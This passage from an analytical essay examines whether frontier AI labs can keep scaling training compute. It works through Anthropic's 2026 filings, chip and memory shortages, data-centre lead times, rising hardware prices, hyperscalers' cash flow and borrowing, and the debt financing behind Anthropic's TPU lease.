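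Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, doesn't show how the company divides its compute. The main cost item, compute and infrastructure, combines the chips that serve customers with those used for other work, so Sacra warns that nobody can calculate Anthropic's gross margin from it. Strauss and O'Reilly add that the filing doesn't report how many tokens the models process for customers or what each token costs, so outsiders can't estimate inference spending from usage either.

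The totals do put a limit on inference. If serving customers still cost 60 cents per dollar of sales, Anthropic would have spent $10.2 billion on it in the third quarter, more than its whole compute bill of $9.9 billion. Either the cost has fallen since 2025 or the reported 60 cents included expenses other than compute. The amount left for R&D depends on how far it fell:

| Cost of serving a dollar of sales | Inference, third quarter of 2026 | Left for R&D | Growth in R&D spending since 2025, as a yearly rate |
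|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 3.9× |
| 40 cents | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 2.7× |
| 50 cents | $8.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 1.3× |

Training spending has historically grown 3.5× a year. Anthropic's R&D budget may be growing slightly faster than that or much more slowly, and a 10-cent difference in serving costs per dollar of sales is enough to change the answer. This uncertainty is a serious gap in the evidence because Anthropic, as the lab with the fastest-growing revenue, is the best candidate for exceeding the trend.

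### Customers and researchers compete for chips

In 2026, demand was so strong that AI companies limited how much customers could use their models. Even record spending on data centres wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026). When chips are this scarce, using more of them for training leaves fewer to serve customers who are ready to pay.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue a lab gives up when it uses compute for training instead of serving customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on all compute. If two-thirds of that compute served customers, each dollar spent on inference brought in about $3.10. If customers were waiting for the capacity, a $500 million training run would then displace about $1.6 billion of sales. A lab under pressure to show investors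 rising revenue therefore has a reason to postpone the run or make it smaller.

However, usage limits are ambiguous evidence that labs did this. Some limits are a way of charging more. Anthropic sells subscriptions with fixed allowances and earns extra when customers exceed them or move to a bigger plan. Where limits did come from a shortage, they also show that the lab kept some compute for research, since it could have paused its experiments and training to serve more people but chose to limit usage instead. Anthropic's purchase of expensive short-term compute is better evidence of a shortage, because a company with spare chips wouldn't have needed it.

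Model training and customer use compete most for computing capacity in the short run. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so for the next few months it can expand one use mainly by shrinking the other or by paying a premium. Over several years, sales can pay for more capacity for both.

### Profits from inference

AI companies can fund training from revenue when customers pay more than it costs to serve them. OpenAI earned about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $1.8 billion on inference. That left $1.9 billion, less than 40% of its R&D compute bill, before it paid any staff. In 2025, Anthropic had $1.8 billion left after inference, enough to cover 44% of its R&D compute. Investors paid for the rest at both companies.

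By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its total spending on compute, including compute for R&D, by about $6 billion. Tully calculates that in the first half of the year the company generated about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending. It could have spent that money on larger training runs without raising more from investors.

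The surplus narrowed in the third quarter, when compute costs rose 77% and revenue rose 47%. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Price cuts explain only a little of this drop. Anthropic estimates that they lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them revenue would have risen about 52%. Expensive short-term compute explains more. If a lab must pay a premium for every extra chip, a surplus from customers buys less training than it seems to.

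### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning, now an important part of post-training, weakens the distinction between serving customers and training models. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, as serving customers is, and it accounts for much of the computing.

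Chips that are suited to serving customers also suit a large part of training. A lab that buys more inference capacity than it needs can use the excess for reinforcement learning, which makes a large investment in serving customers less risky and may indirectly help training. But a lab can't always switch chips to training, because it may not control the ones a cloud company uses to sell the lab's models. Anthropic earns more than 40% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces.

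Recent hardware improvements have been especially useful for running AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. If a lab's own capacity to run agents also grew 4.6× while its customers' demand for agent work quadrupled, the share of that capacity needed to serve customers would fall by about 13%, freeing some for research.

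Reinforcement learning can also make training budgets grow faster than measured training compute. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%. (Their appendix uses an even lower range, 1% to 10%.) If the figures are 25% for pre-training and 10% for reinforcement learning, a lab that doubles the budget of a pre-training run by spending the same amount on reinforcement learning increases its training compute by only 40%. Some of the money from coding agents could therefore go into training and improve the models while raising the FLOP trend much less than the spending would suggest.

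### How a changing share affects the largest run

The effect of all these choices on the historical trend depends on how much of a lab's computing over a year goes into its largest run:

growth of the largest run = growth of the lab's total compute × (new share ÷ old share).

Suppose a lab's total compute grows 4× in a year, about as fast as OpenAI's has grown, and its largest training run starts at 10% of the total.

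| Largest run's share of the lab's compute | Calculation | Growth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 7% | 4 × 0.7 | 2.8× |
| Stays at 10% | 4 × 1 | 4× |
| Rises from 10% to 15% | 4 × 1.5 | 6× |

With the same growth in total compute, the largest run can end up well below its historical trend or a little above it, depending on the share of compute the lab gives it. The lab would have to raise that share to 12.5% to stay exactly on the 5× trend.

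A similar drop may have happened at OpenAI in 2025, when R&D fell from about 74% of its compute budget to about half. If final runs kept the same fraction of R&D, their share of the whole budget fell from about 7% to 5%, nearly the same proportional drop as from 10% to 7%. Growth in the number of paying customers would have caused this without any decision to put less of the research budget into final runs.

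A lab can reverse the fall in the share of its compute that goes to its largest training run, since it controls how it uses most of its chips. But raising the share speeds up the growth of that run only while the share is rising. If a lab's total compute grew 4× a year, growing its largest run 6× a year for three years would mean raising the share from, say, 10% to 34%. If serving customers still used half of its compute, only 16% would be left for experiments and all other research. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs.

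A lab whose largest run starts at 5% of its compute has more room to raise that share. Three years of 6× growth a year would take the run to 17% of the lab's compute, and five years to 38%. Because final runs have used a low share of compute so far, their growth could temporarily accelerate if the lab thinks one enormous run is worth more than the experiments or sales it would have to give up.

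## How quickly does money become working chips?

A lab that decides to spend more on its largest training run can rent a few hundred chips within days, but an order large enough to need a new chip factory can take five years to fill. If many companies order at once, some of the extra money raises prices instead of adding capacity.

### Longer waits at larger scales

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in September 2025, predicted that growth in labs' computing capacity would soon slow. They argue that investors don't know how much a far larger model would earn. In the GATE model, the best level of AI investment today is $25 trillion, but Edelman and Ho doubt this result. Hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold increase in scale would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure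 in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to pay for a tenfold increase and see what the new models earn before deciding on the next increase.

Each step also has a longer lead time, which is the time between deciding to buy or build computing capacity and being able to use it. Edelman and Ho estimate lead times as follows:

| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
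|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

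Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips when it expanded one of its research clusters. Upgrading a chip factory takes longer. ASML, which supplies most of the equipment, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and the chipmaker then has to install it and reduce the share of chips that come out defective. A new factory in the United States has typically taken about two and a half years to build, and permits can add several more years.

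Together, these estimates imply about a year of extra lead time for every tenfold increase in investment. Edelman and Ho applied this to OpenAI, which they thought had compute worth over $15 billion. Its spending on compute had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, or 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to around 2035, which implies growth of about 1.6× a year. The forecast covers a lab's total compute, and they thought training compute could stay on its trend for another one or two years.

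Longer lead times slow growth only if investors wait for results. Suppose a lab places a larger order every year without waiting. If delivery takes three years instead of one, each batch of chips arrives two years later, but capacity grows just as fast as before. If the lab instead places each order only after the previous one has paid off, the length of the whole cycle determines its growth:

yearly growth factor = 10^(1 ÷ years per tenfold increase).

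A two-year cycle gives growth of 3.2× a year, a three-year cycle 2.2× and a five-year cycle 1.6×.

Edelman and Ho give several reasons why they might be wrong. Investors might not need to wait for sales if better benchmarks could predict a model's economic value. Builders can also work much faster, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days. They can apply for permits before raising the money, and a government-backed project could spend heavily to save time. More speculatively, robots could speed up construction. Edelman and Ho think it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months to the lead time "instead of 8 months". (Elsewhere they use a year instead of eight months, and a year fits their table better.) Even so, they don't think lead times could fall enough to prevent a slowdown.

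### What happened in the following year

Epoch AI found that spending on compute has grown 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× a year at Anthropic, faster than the 2.2× a year in Edelman and Ho's baseline. If OpenAI's stock of compute also grew 3× a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars in 2029. The spending figures are only a weak test of the forecast, because labs had ordered much of the capacity that arrived in 2026 before the forecast came out. Higher prices also account for part of the extra spending.

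Investors have been less cautious than Edelman and Ho expected. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of borrowing for Anthropic's chips and data centres, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged in 2026. Lenders are releasing the money for the chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. This differs from stepwise investment because each payment depends on the delivery of equipment that the lenders can claim if Anthropic stops paying, rather than on how well its models sell. However, $50 billion is only about seven times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, which is within the tenfold step that Edelman and Ho thought investors would accept. The borrowing therefore doesn't show that investors would pay for a hundredfold increase without seeing results.

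Anthropic also saved time by using five data-centre projects from different developers, totalling 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. A developer that already has a site, permits and a large power connection can start much sooner than one that has to find them. Building five medium-sized data centres at once needn't take longer than building one, so a lab's lead time depends less on its size. Using several sites doesn't help with a chip shortage, since they all need chips.

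Data centres have mostly gone up within the times Edelman and Ho gave, or faster. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* now puts the time from empty land to a working site at under two years for the largest projects. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI infers them from permits, company statements and satellite images. When it has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

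Builders have missed some of their targets by months rather than years. Colossus 2 was due to reach a gigawatt in February 2026 and OpenAI's Abilene site in July. In Epoch AI's later data, Colossus 2 had about 560,000 H100-equivalents in April and Abilene had 510,000 in late May. Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts should support about a million, so each site was probably running at 0.6 to 0.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach that million in November. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is now scheduled earlier than Edelman and Ho expected. They expected it in late 2029 or 2030, but it is now due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

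Installing chips has also become quicker. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery. Epoch AI notes that by late 2025 it was doing so "within weeks."

Power could still become the slowest part. In a 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chip production did, and estimated that new power stations would need three to five years of planning. So far, shortages of chip components have held back production more visibly than power has.

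### Which components ran short

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and supplies it quickly. A shortage of logic, memory, or the advanced packaging that joins them limits the number of finished chips, however much a lab is willing to pay.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to the four leading US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the main limit, and these companies used nearly all the advanced packaging that TSMC could supply. TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025, and the four companies' share fell to 80–85%.

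Memory then became the main limit. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, because they were making more chips and putting more memory in each one. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. The three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

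Logic was easier to get because AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic manufacturing capacity. AI companies could take more of it by outbidding makers of phones and personal computers, without waiting for new factories. This will get harder as AI chips take a larger share and Nvidia moves to a newer manufacturing process for its Rubin generation.

High-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Allowing for errors in all the cost estimates at once, the later figure could be between 54% and 73%. Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of this money bought more memory for each chip, so higher prices don't fully explain the rising share.

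These shortages show that money can increase supply, but only after a delay. TSMC relieved the packaging shortage within about a year, and memory then ran short. A burst of revenue in 2026 may therefore pay for factory capacity that only starts producing in late 2027 or 2028.

### Higher prices for the same chips

When buyers spend more, the increase divides into two parts:

growth in spending = growth in quantity × growth in price.

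If suppliers can't produce more chips for a year, all the extra spending goes into higher prices. One lab can still get more chips by outbidding another, but this doesn't increase the total number the labs get.

The rental market behaved much like this in early 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). (Epoch AI's figure of about 30%, mentioned earlier, is for 2026 alone.) The price rose even though most people in the market had expected older chips to become cheaper as Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips arrived. Customers reserved all the capacity due to come online before August or September. At $2.35, a dollar rents 28% less computing time than at $1.70. Labs that had signed long contracts at the old price avoided the increase until they needed more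 capacity.

High demand can delay new capacity. As memory prices rose, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs increased. Some cloud companies then expected lower profits from new servers and postponed or abandoned plans to install them.

In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing 3× to 4× a year, while demand was growing about 10× a year. The two estimates are hard to compare directly, but a gap this wide is consistent with the usage limits and rising prices of 2026.

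Server orders show the same delay between spending and capacity. In the quarter ending in July 2026, Dell received $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers but recorded only $16.4 billion of revenue from them, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Its unfilled orders totaled $95 billion, nearly six quarters of sales at that rate. Dell's AI server revenue had doubled in a year, mostly because it sold more units, so the extra spending wasn't all going to higher prices.

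Labs can avoid the worst prices by ordering early, but, as Axios points out, they often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. They lose money on idle chips if they buy too much and may lose customers to a rival if they buy too little. A lab that needs more compute quickly after an unexpected surge in revenue therefore pays high prices, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

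### What spending in 2027 will buy

Much of the growth in AI spending forecast for 2027 comes from higher equipment prices. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, predicts that memory of all kinds will take up 68% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary server memory to rise about 270% in 2026. The price of high-bandwidth memory could rise 70% to 140% in 2027.

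The bank UBS expects something similar. Its estimates of worldwide AI capex, reported by 潘, in *瑞银上调AI资本支出预测*, divide spending as follows:

| AI capex | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $71 billion | $367 billion | $923 billion |
| Everything else | $435 billion | $631 billion | $525 billion |
| Total | $506 billion | $998 billion | $1,447 billion |

Memory accounts for about 90% of the increase between 2025 and 2027. In 2027, spending on everything else falls by 17% even though total spending rises by 45%.

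TrendForce's own figures suggest how much of this is price. In its August forecast, total capex rises 50% in 2027 and memory's share goes from 47% to 68%, so spending on memory grows about 2.2-fold. The supply of server memory and high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits, grows only 27%. Dividing 2.2 by 1.27 gives a price increase of around 70%, though this is rough because the spending total also includes the flash memory used for storage. On a logarithmic scale, less than a third of the growth in memory spending would come from buying more memory rather than from higher prices.

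These forecasts may exaggerate memory's share. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce also expects AI server shipments to grow almost 36% in 2027. If shipments grow that much while spending on everything except memory falls 17%, as UBS forecasts, the other parts of each server would have to become nearly 40% cheaper. That seems unlikely when chipmakers are moving to more complex designs and newer factories. Buyers could get by with less memory in each server, as TrendForce suggests, but that would reduce memory's share.

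Nvidia's prices imply a much smaller increase for complete systems. Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, cites press reports that Nvidia has told large customers to expect servers shipped in early 2027 to cost over 15% more (around 17% in one report) because of memory.

Suppose that spending rises 70% in a year, as hyperscalers' capex has recently, and equipment prices rise 15%. Buyers then get 1.70 ÷ 1.15 = 1.48 times as much equipment of the same kind, or 48% more servers.

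New chips are also better than old ones. If they would have offered 1.45 times as much computing power per dollar at unchanged prices, the computing power bought in a year grows by 1.48 × 1.45, or about 2.1×. The table shows how the result changes with the price increase:

| Price increase | Growth in equipment bought | Growth in computing power bought | Spending growth needed for 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
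| None | 1.70× | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| 15% | 1.48× | 2.1× | 2.0× |
| 40% | 1.21× | 1.8× | 2.4× |

The last row uses the increase in revenue per AI server that TrendForce's 2027 forecast implies. That figure probably overstates the price increase, because the newer servers are also more powerful. But even with a 15% price increase, spending has to nearly double to buy 70% more capacity.

A lab trying to speed up its training runs would face the same problem. At stable prices, it would have to raise spending about 4.1× a year to exceed 6× growth in training compute, and 3.4× to stay on the 5× trend. If prices rose 15% in a year, it would have to raise spending that year by nearly 4.8× to exceed 6× growth and about 4× to stay on trend.

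A single price increase lowers growth only in the year it happens. Prices would have to keep rising to hold growth down for longer, but some recent memory contracts cap prices. New memory factories should also start adding supply in the second half of 2027. If prices then fall, a given budget will buy more chips, and growth could briefly exceed its usual rate.

### How long a training run can last

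Labs have reduced their need for more chips by running the same ones for longer, but they may soon reach the nine-month limit that Epoch AI calculated. The limit depends on how quickly chips and algorithms improve.

Suppose a lab wants to finish a model on a fixed date and has a fixed budget for its cluster. Starting earlier gives it more training time, but commits it to the chips and methods available at the start. If those improve at a continuous rate g, a run of T years produces an amount of effective compute proportional to

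T × e^(−gT).

Effective compute here means the number of operations adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. The first term grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run must start earlier, with older technology. The product is largest when T = 1 ÷ g.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that price-performance improves 1.35×. This gives

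T = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing at 1.4× a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

In this formula, effective compute falls gradually as a run gets shorter or longer than the best length of 8.6 months. A 13-month run still produces 91% of the maximum. A 4.3-month run starts later, with better technology, so it produces 82% of the maximum for about half the cost. A lab with other uses for its chips might therefore stop lengthening its runs well before nine months.

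Faster research on algorithms would shorten the best length for a training run. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, that length would be under six months. Coding agents could bring in revenue to buy more chips and also speed up this research, which might give labs a reason to use those chips for shorter training runs.

Rising budgets could also shorten training runs, since a lab that waited to start could afford a larger cluster. Epoch AI left this effect out because it thinks labs can add new chips to a run already in progress. That takes extra engineering, but it lets a lab start early without being limited to the chips it started with.

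Once runs stop getting longer, the computing power used for the largest run has to grow 5× a year instead of 3.6× to stay on the historical trend. With price-performance improving 1.45× a year, the cost of the cluster would have to grow 3.4× a year instead of 2.5×. The amortised cost of a run would grow at the same rate as before, but the lab, or the company it rents from, would have to pay much more up front for the chips.

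The computing power of the largest single data centre has grown about 3.3× a year, so even a lab that used a whole site for one run would fall below the 5× trend. To stay on trend, it could spread the run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have done, or try to build faster. The cost of the cluster would then grow about 41-fold over three years, compared with 15-fold if runs could keep getting longer.

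## Can the money be raised?

The hyperscalers own many of the data centres where frontier labs train models, and until recently they paid for these centres almost entirely from their own earnings. In 2026 their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses bring in. Further growth in spending now depends more on lenders and shareholders, who have to judge whether AI will earn the money back.

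### The hyperscalers' own cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before investment, and subtracting capex gives free cash flow. Epoch AI took both figures from the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and fitted an exponential trend to each from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. The ratio of capex to cash flow therefore rose by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or 1.38, each year. At that rate, capex overtakes cash flow after

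years = log(operating cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ log(1.38).

On these trends, a company that spends half its operating cash flow on capex would be spending all of it in a little over two years. For these five companies, capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI found that the date moves between the second and fourth quarters depending on when the cash-flow fit starts, and that adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter. The method also does not count any extra cash that the new data centres might earn.

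Capex passed operating cash flow about when expected. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Capex had never exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had $143.5 billion left over after capex. Ehsan's figures imply that capex doubled in a year while operating cash flow rose about 29%, faster than its trend, so the shortfall came from higher spending rather than weak business.

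Cash flow was weaker in the third quarter. Across the four largest companies, leaving out Oracle, it grew only 10% from a year earlier while capex grew 108%, according to 潘. Alphabet and Meta ran short well before their trends implied:

| Company | When capex overtakes cash flow on Epoch AI's trends | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already had | Negative over its 2026 financial year |
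| Amazon | Around the time of the analysis | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The quarterly figures come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, who notes that some had unusual causes. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of chips to sell, though it would have been short of cash even without the fine. Outside suppliers delivered some of Microsoft's capacity late, which delayed its spending and made its cash flow look healthier. The figures also look better over a full year. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the 12 months to September, though this was 70% less than a year before.

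A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative. If it buys $60 billion of servers that it expects to last six years, it pays the cash at once but records a cost of only $10 billion a year. All five companies are still profitable, and their cloud businesses are growing quickly, with third-quarter revenue up 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan."

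### Where the extra cash comes from

The companies first cut payments to shareholders. They spent $13.6 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, down 83%. Cutting the rest would free little more, since $13.6 billion covers about a week of the five companies' capex. They can also draw on savings. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), which would cover a little over two quarters of its capex.

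Borrowing can supply much more. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that the five companies' new debt rose from 9% of capex in their 2024 financial years to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Their total debt reached about $700 billion. The four largest each owe no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so they can borrow a good deal more before their credit ratings suffer. Oracle is in a weaker position. Its capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), and in July the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to one step above junk.

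Companies can also sell new shares. Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion share sale in June 2026, though it set aside $40 billion of that mainly to cover taxes on employees' shares. Selling new shares leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company, and they have become less patient with AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its third-quarter results, and Meta's fell 7%.

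Some of the spending never appears as a hyperscaler's capex or debt. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors are paying the rest, and Meta will rent the buildings from them from 2028 and 2029. Its commitment to years of rent is similar to a commitment to repay a loan, but the debt belongs to somebody else. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease commitments that don't yet appear on the five companies' balance sheets. Comparing capex with cash flow therefore understates how much they have promised to pay.

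### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts of AI spending count different companies, so their totals aren't directly comparable:

| Source | Companies counted | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720 billion to $740 billion of capex in 2026 |
| TrendForce | The five hyperscalers, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion in 2026, over $1.5 trillion in 2027 |
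| S&P Global Ratings | The five hyperscalers and SpaceX | Negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with recovery in 2029 at the earliest |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence | The five hyperscalers | $5.8 trillion of capex from 2026 to 2030 |

TrendForce expects hyperscalers' capital spending to grow 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had previously expected growth of 50%.

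The two S&P forecasts come from separate parts of the same company. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) describes the work of S&P's rating agency, which generally assumes in its models that AI revenue growth speeds up in 2028 and that capex grows more slowly. The recovery in free cash flow therefore depends partly on the companies slowing the growth of their spending, which would also slow the growth of compute.

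S&P's data business expects a larger slowdown. It forecasts $5.8 trillion in capital spending by the five companies over five years, as reported in 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If they spend about $780 billion in 2026, their spending would grow only 20% a year afterwards to reach that total. With price-performance improving 1.45× a year, the computing power they buy would grow about 1.7× a year, compared with about 2.5× for recent chip sales.

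But analysts have been too cautious before. Their average forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, and their five-year total was $5.3 trillion as recently as August. The 20% figure is useful mainly for showing that the growth in current financial forecasts is far below what an acceleration would require, or even what would sustain the recent pace.

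The table shows how much outside money the recent pace would require if operating cash flow is $740 billion and capex $780 billion in 2026, and both then follow Epoch AI's trends. The last column compares that amount with all the bonds that financially strong companies are selling in 2026. *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bonds will exceed $305 billion this year, or about 8% of that market, which implies a total of about $3.8 trillion.

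| Year | Capex | Operating cash flow | Gap | Gap as a share of the 2026 bond market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.33 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $0.42 trillion | 11% |
| 2028 | $2.25 trillion | $1.12 trillion | $1.13 trillion | 30% |
| 2029 | $3.83 trillion | $1.38 trillion | $2.45 trillion | 64% |

The companies could probably fill the gap in 2027, since it isn't much larger than what they are already borrowing. The gap in 2028 would be difficult to fill, and the one in 2029 would need more lenders than the bond market is likely to supply. If AI sales raised the growth of operating cash flow to 40% a year, the gap in 2028 would shrink to about $0.8 trillion, and lenders would have better reasons to fill it. If capex instead doubled every year, as it did in 2026, the gap would reach $2 trillion in 2028. Even if capex grew 70% a year, training runs could stay on their historical trend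 only by taking a rising share of the world's chips.

### How Anthropic borrowed for its chips

A lab doesn't need the money to buy chips if someone else will buy them and rent them to it. Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips this way, in a deal that used $34.5 billion of debt. Epoch AI describes how the deal works.

Anthropic has agreed to lease the chips for five years. A separate company created for the deal then borrows from investors led by the investment firm Apollo, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips.

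The lenders fall into three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | First |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | First |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees the $30 billion in the first two classes, A1 and A2. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Suppose the full $34.5 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders get that $20 billion, Broadcom pays them the other $10 billion, and the B lenders lose everything. If the chips sell for $32 billion, the B lenders get $2 billion back and Broadcom pays nothing. Broadcom's loss is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

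Anthropic's data centres have similar backing. It rents them through Fluidstack, a cloud company, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, the $3.2 billion of debt still carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its best evidence is that Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan when its revenue run rate was under $9 billion. Labs with far more revenue should be able to borrow more.

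The guarantees make this evidence weaker than the total makes it look. Lenders of only $4.5 billion, or 13% of the chip debt, are relying on Anthropic and the chips' resale value without Broadcom's backing. The other lenders were mostly trusting Broadcom. We don't know how much they would have lent without it, because nobody offered them that deal.

B lenders receive an interest rate 2.75 percentage points higher than A2 lenders do, partly because they have no guarantee and partly because they are repaid last. Paying the higher rate on the whole A2 class would cost Anthropic about $660 million more a year. That is less than a week of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic could easily have afforded it. The guarantee matters more if cautious investors would have refused to lend without it at any reasonable rate.

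Growth through this kind of financing also depends on how much the guarantors can promise. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for frontier labs through 2028. On the same terms as the first deal, 20 gigawatts would take up to $690 billion of debt and $600 billion of guarantees. Broadcom would struggle to make guarantees that large credible, especially since a collapse in AI demand would hurt its own sales just as the labs defaulted. Google faces the same problem, and its parent company, Alphabet, already has $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

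Smaller cloud companies also describe being able to borrow when a large, profitable company backs the deal, though they draw the opposite conclusion, that capital is a tighter bottleneck than compute. They make this claim in a sponsored article in The Information, which is weak evidence for it because it relies on executives from three companies that need to raise capital. But one of the executives, Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, says that lenders will always finance "investment-grade customer contracts", meaning contracts with customers whose credit is good. Nebius, another of the three companies, could borrow on the strength of Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any capacity that Nebius couldn't sell.

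A lack of money therefore looks unlikely to hold back a leading lab during 2027. The 2026 deals are much weaker evidence about 2028 and later, when staying on trend would take several times as much money and the companies giving the guarantees will themselves be borrowing heavily.

### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's funding round

Investors who buy a lab's shares have no supplier guarantee, so share sales are a better test of their trust in the lab. Two share sales in late 2026 had very different results.

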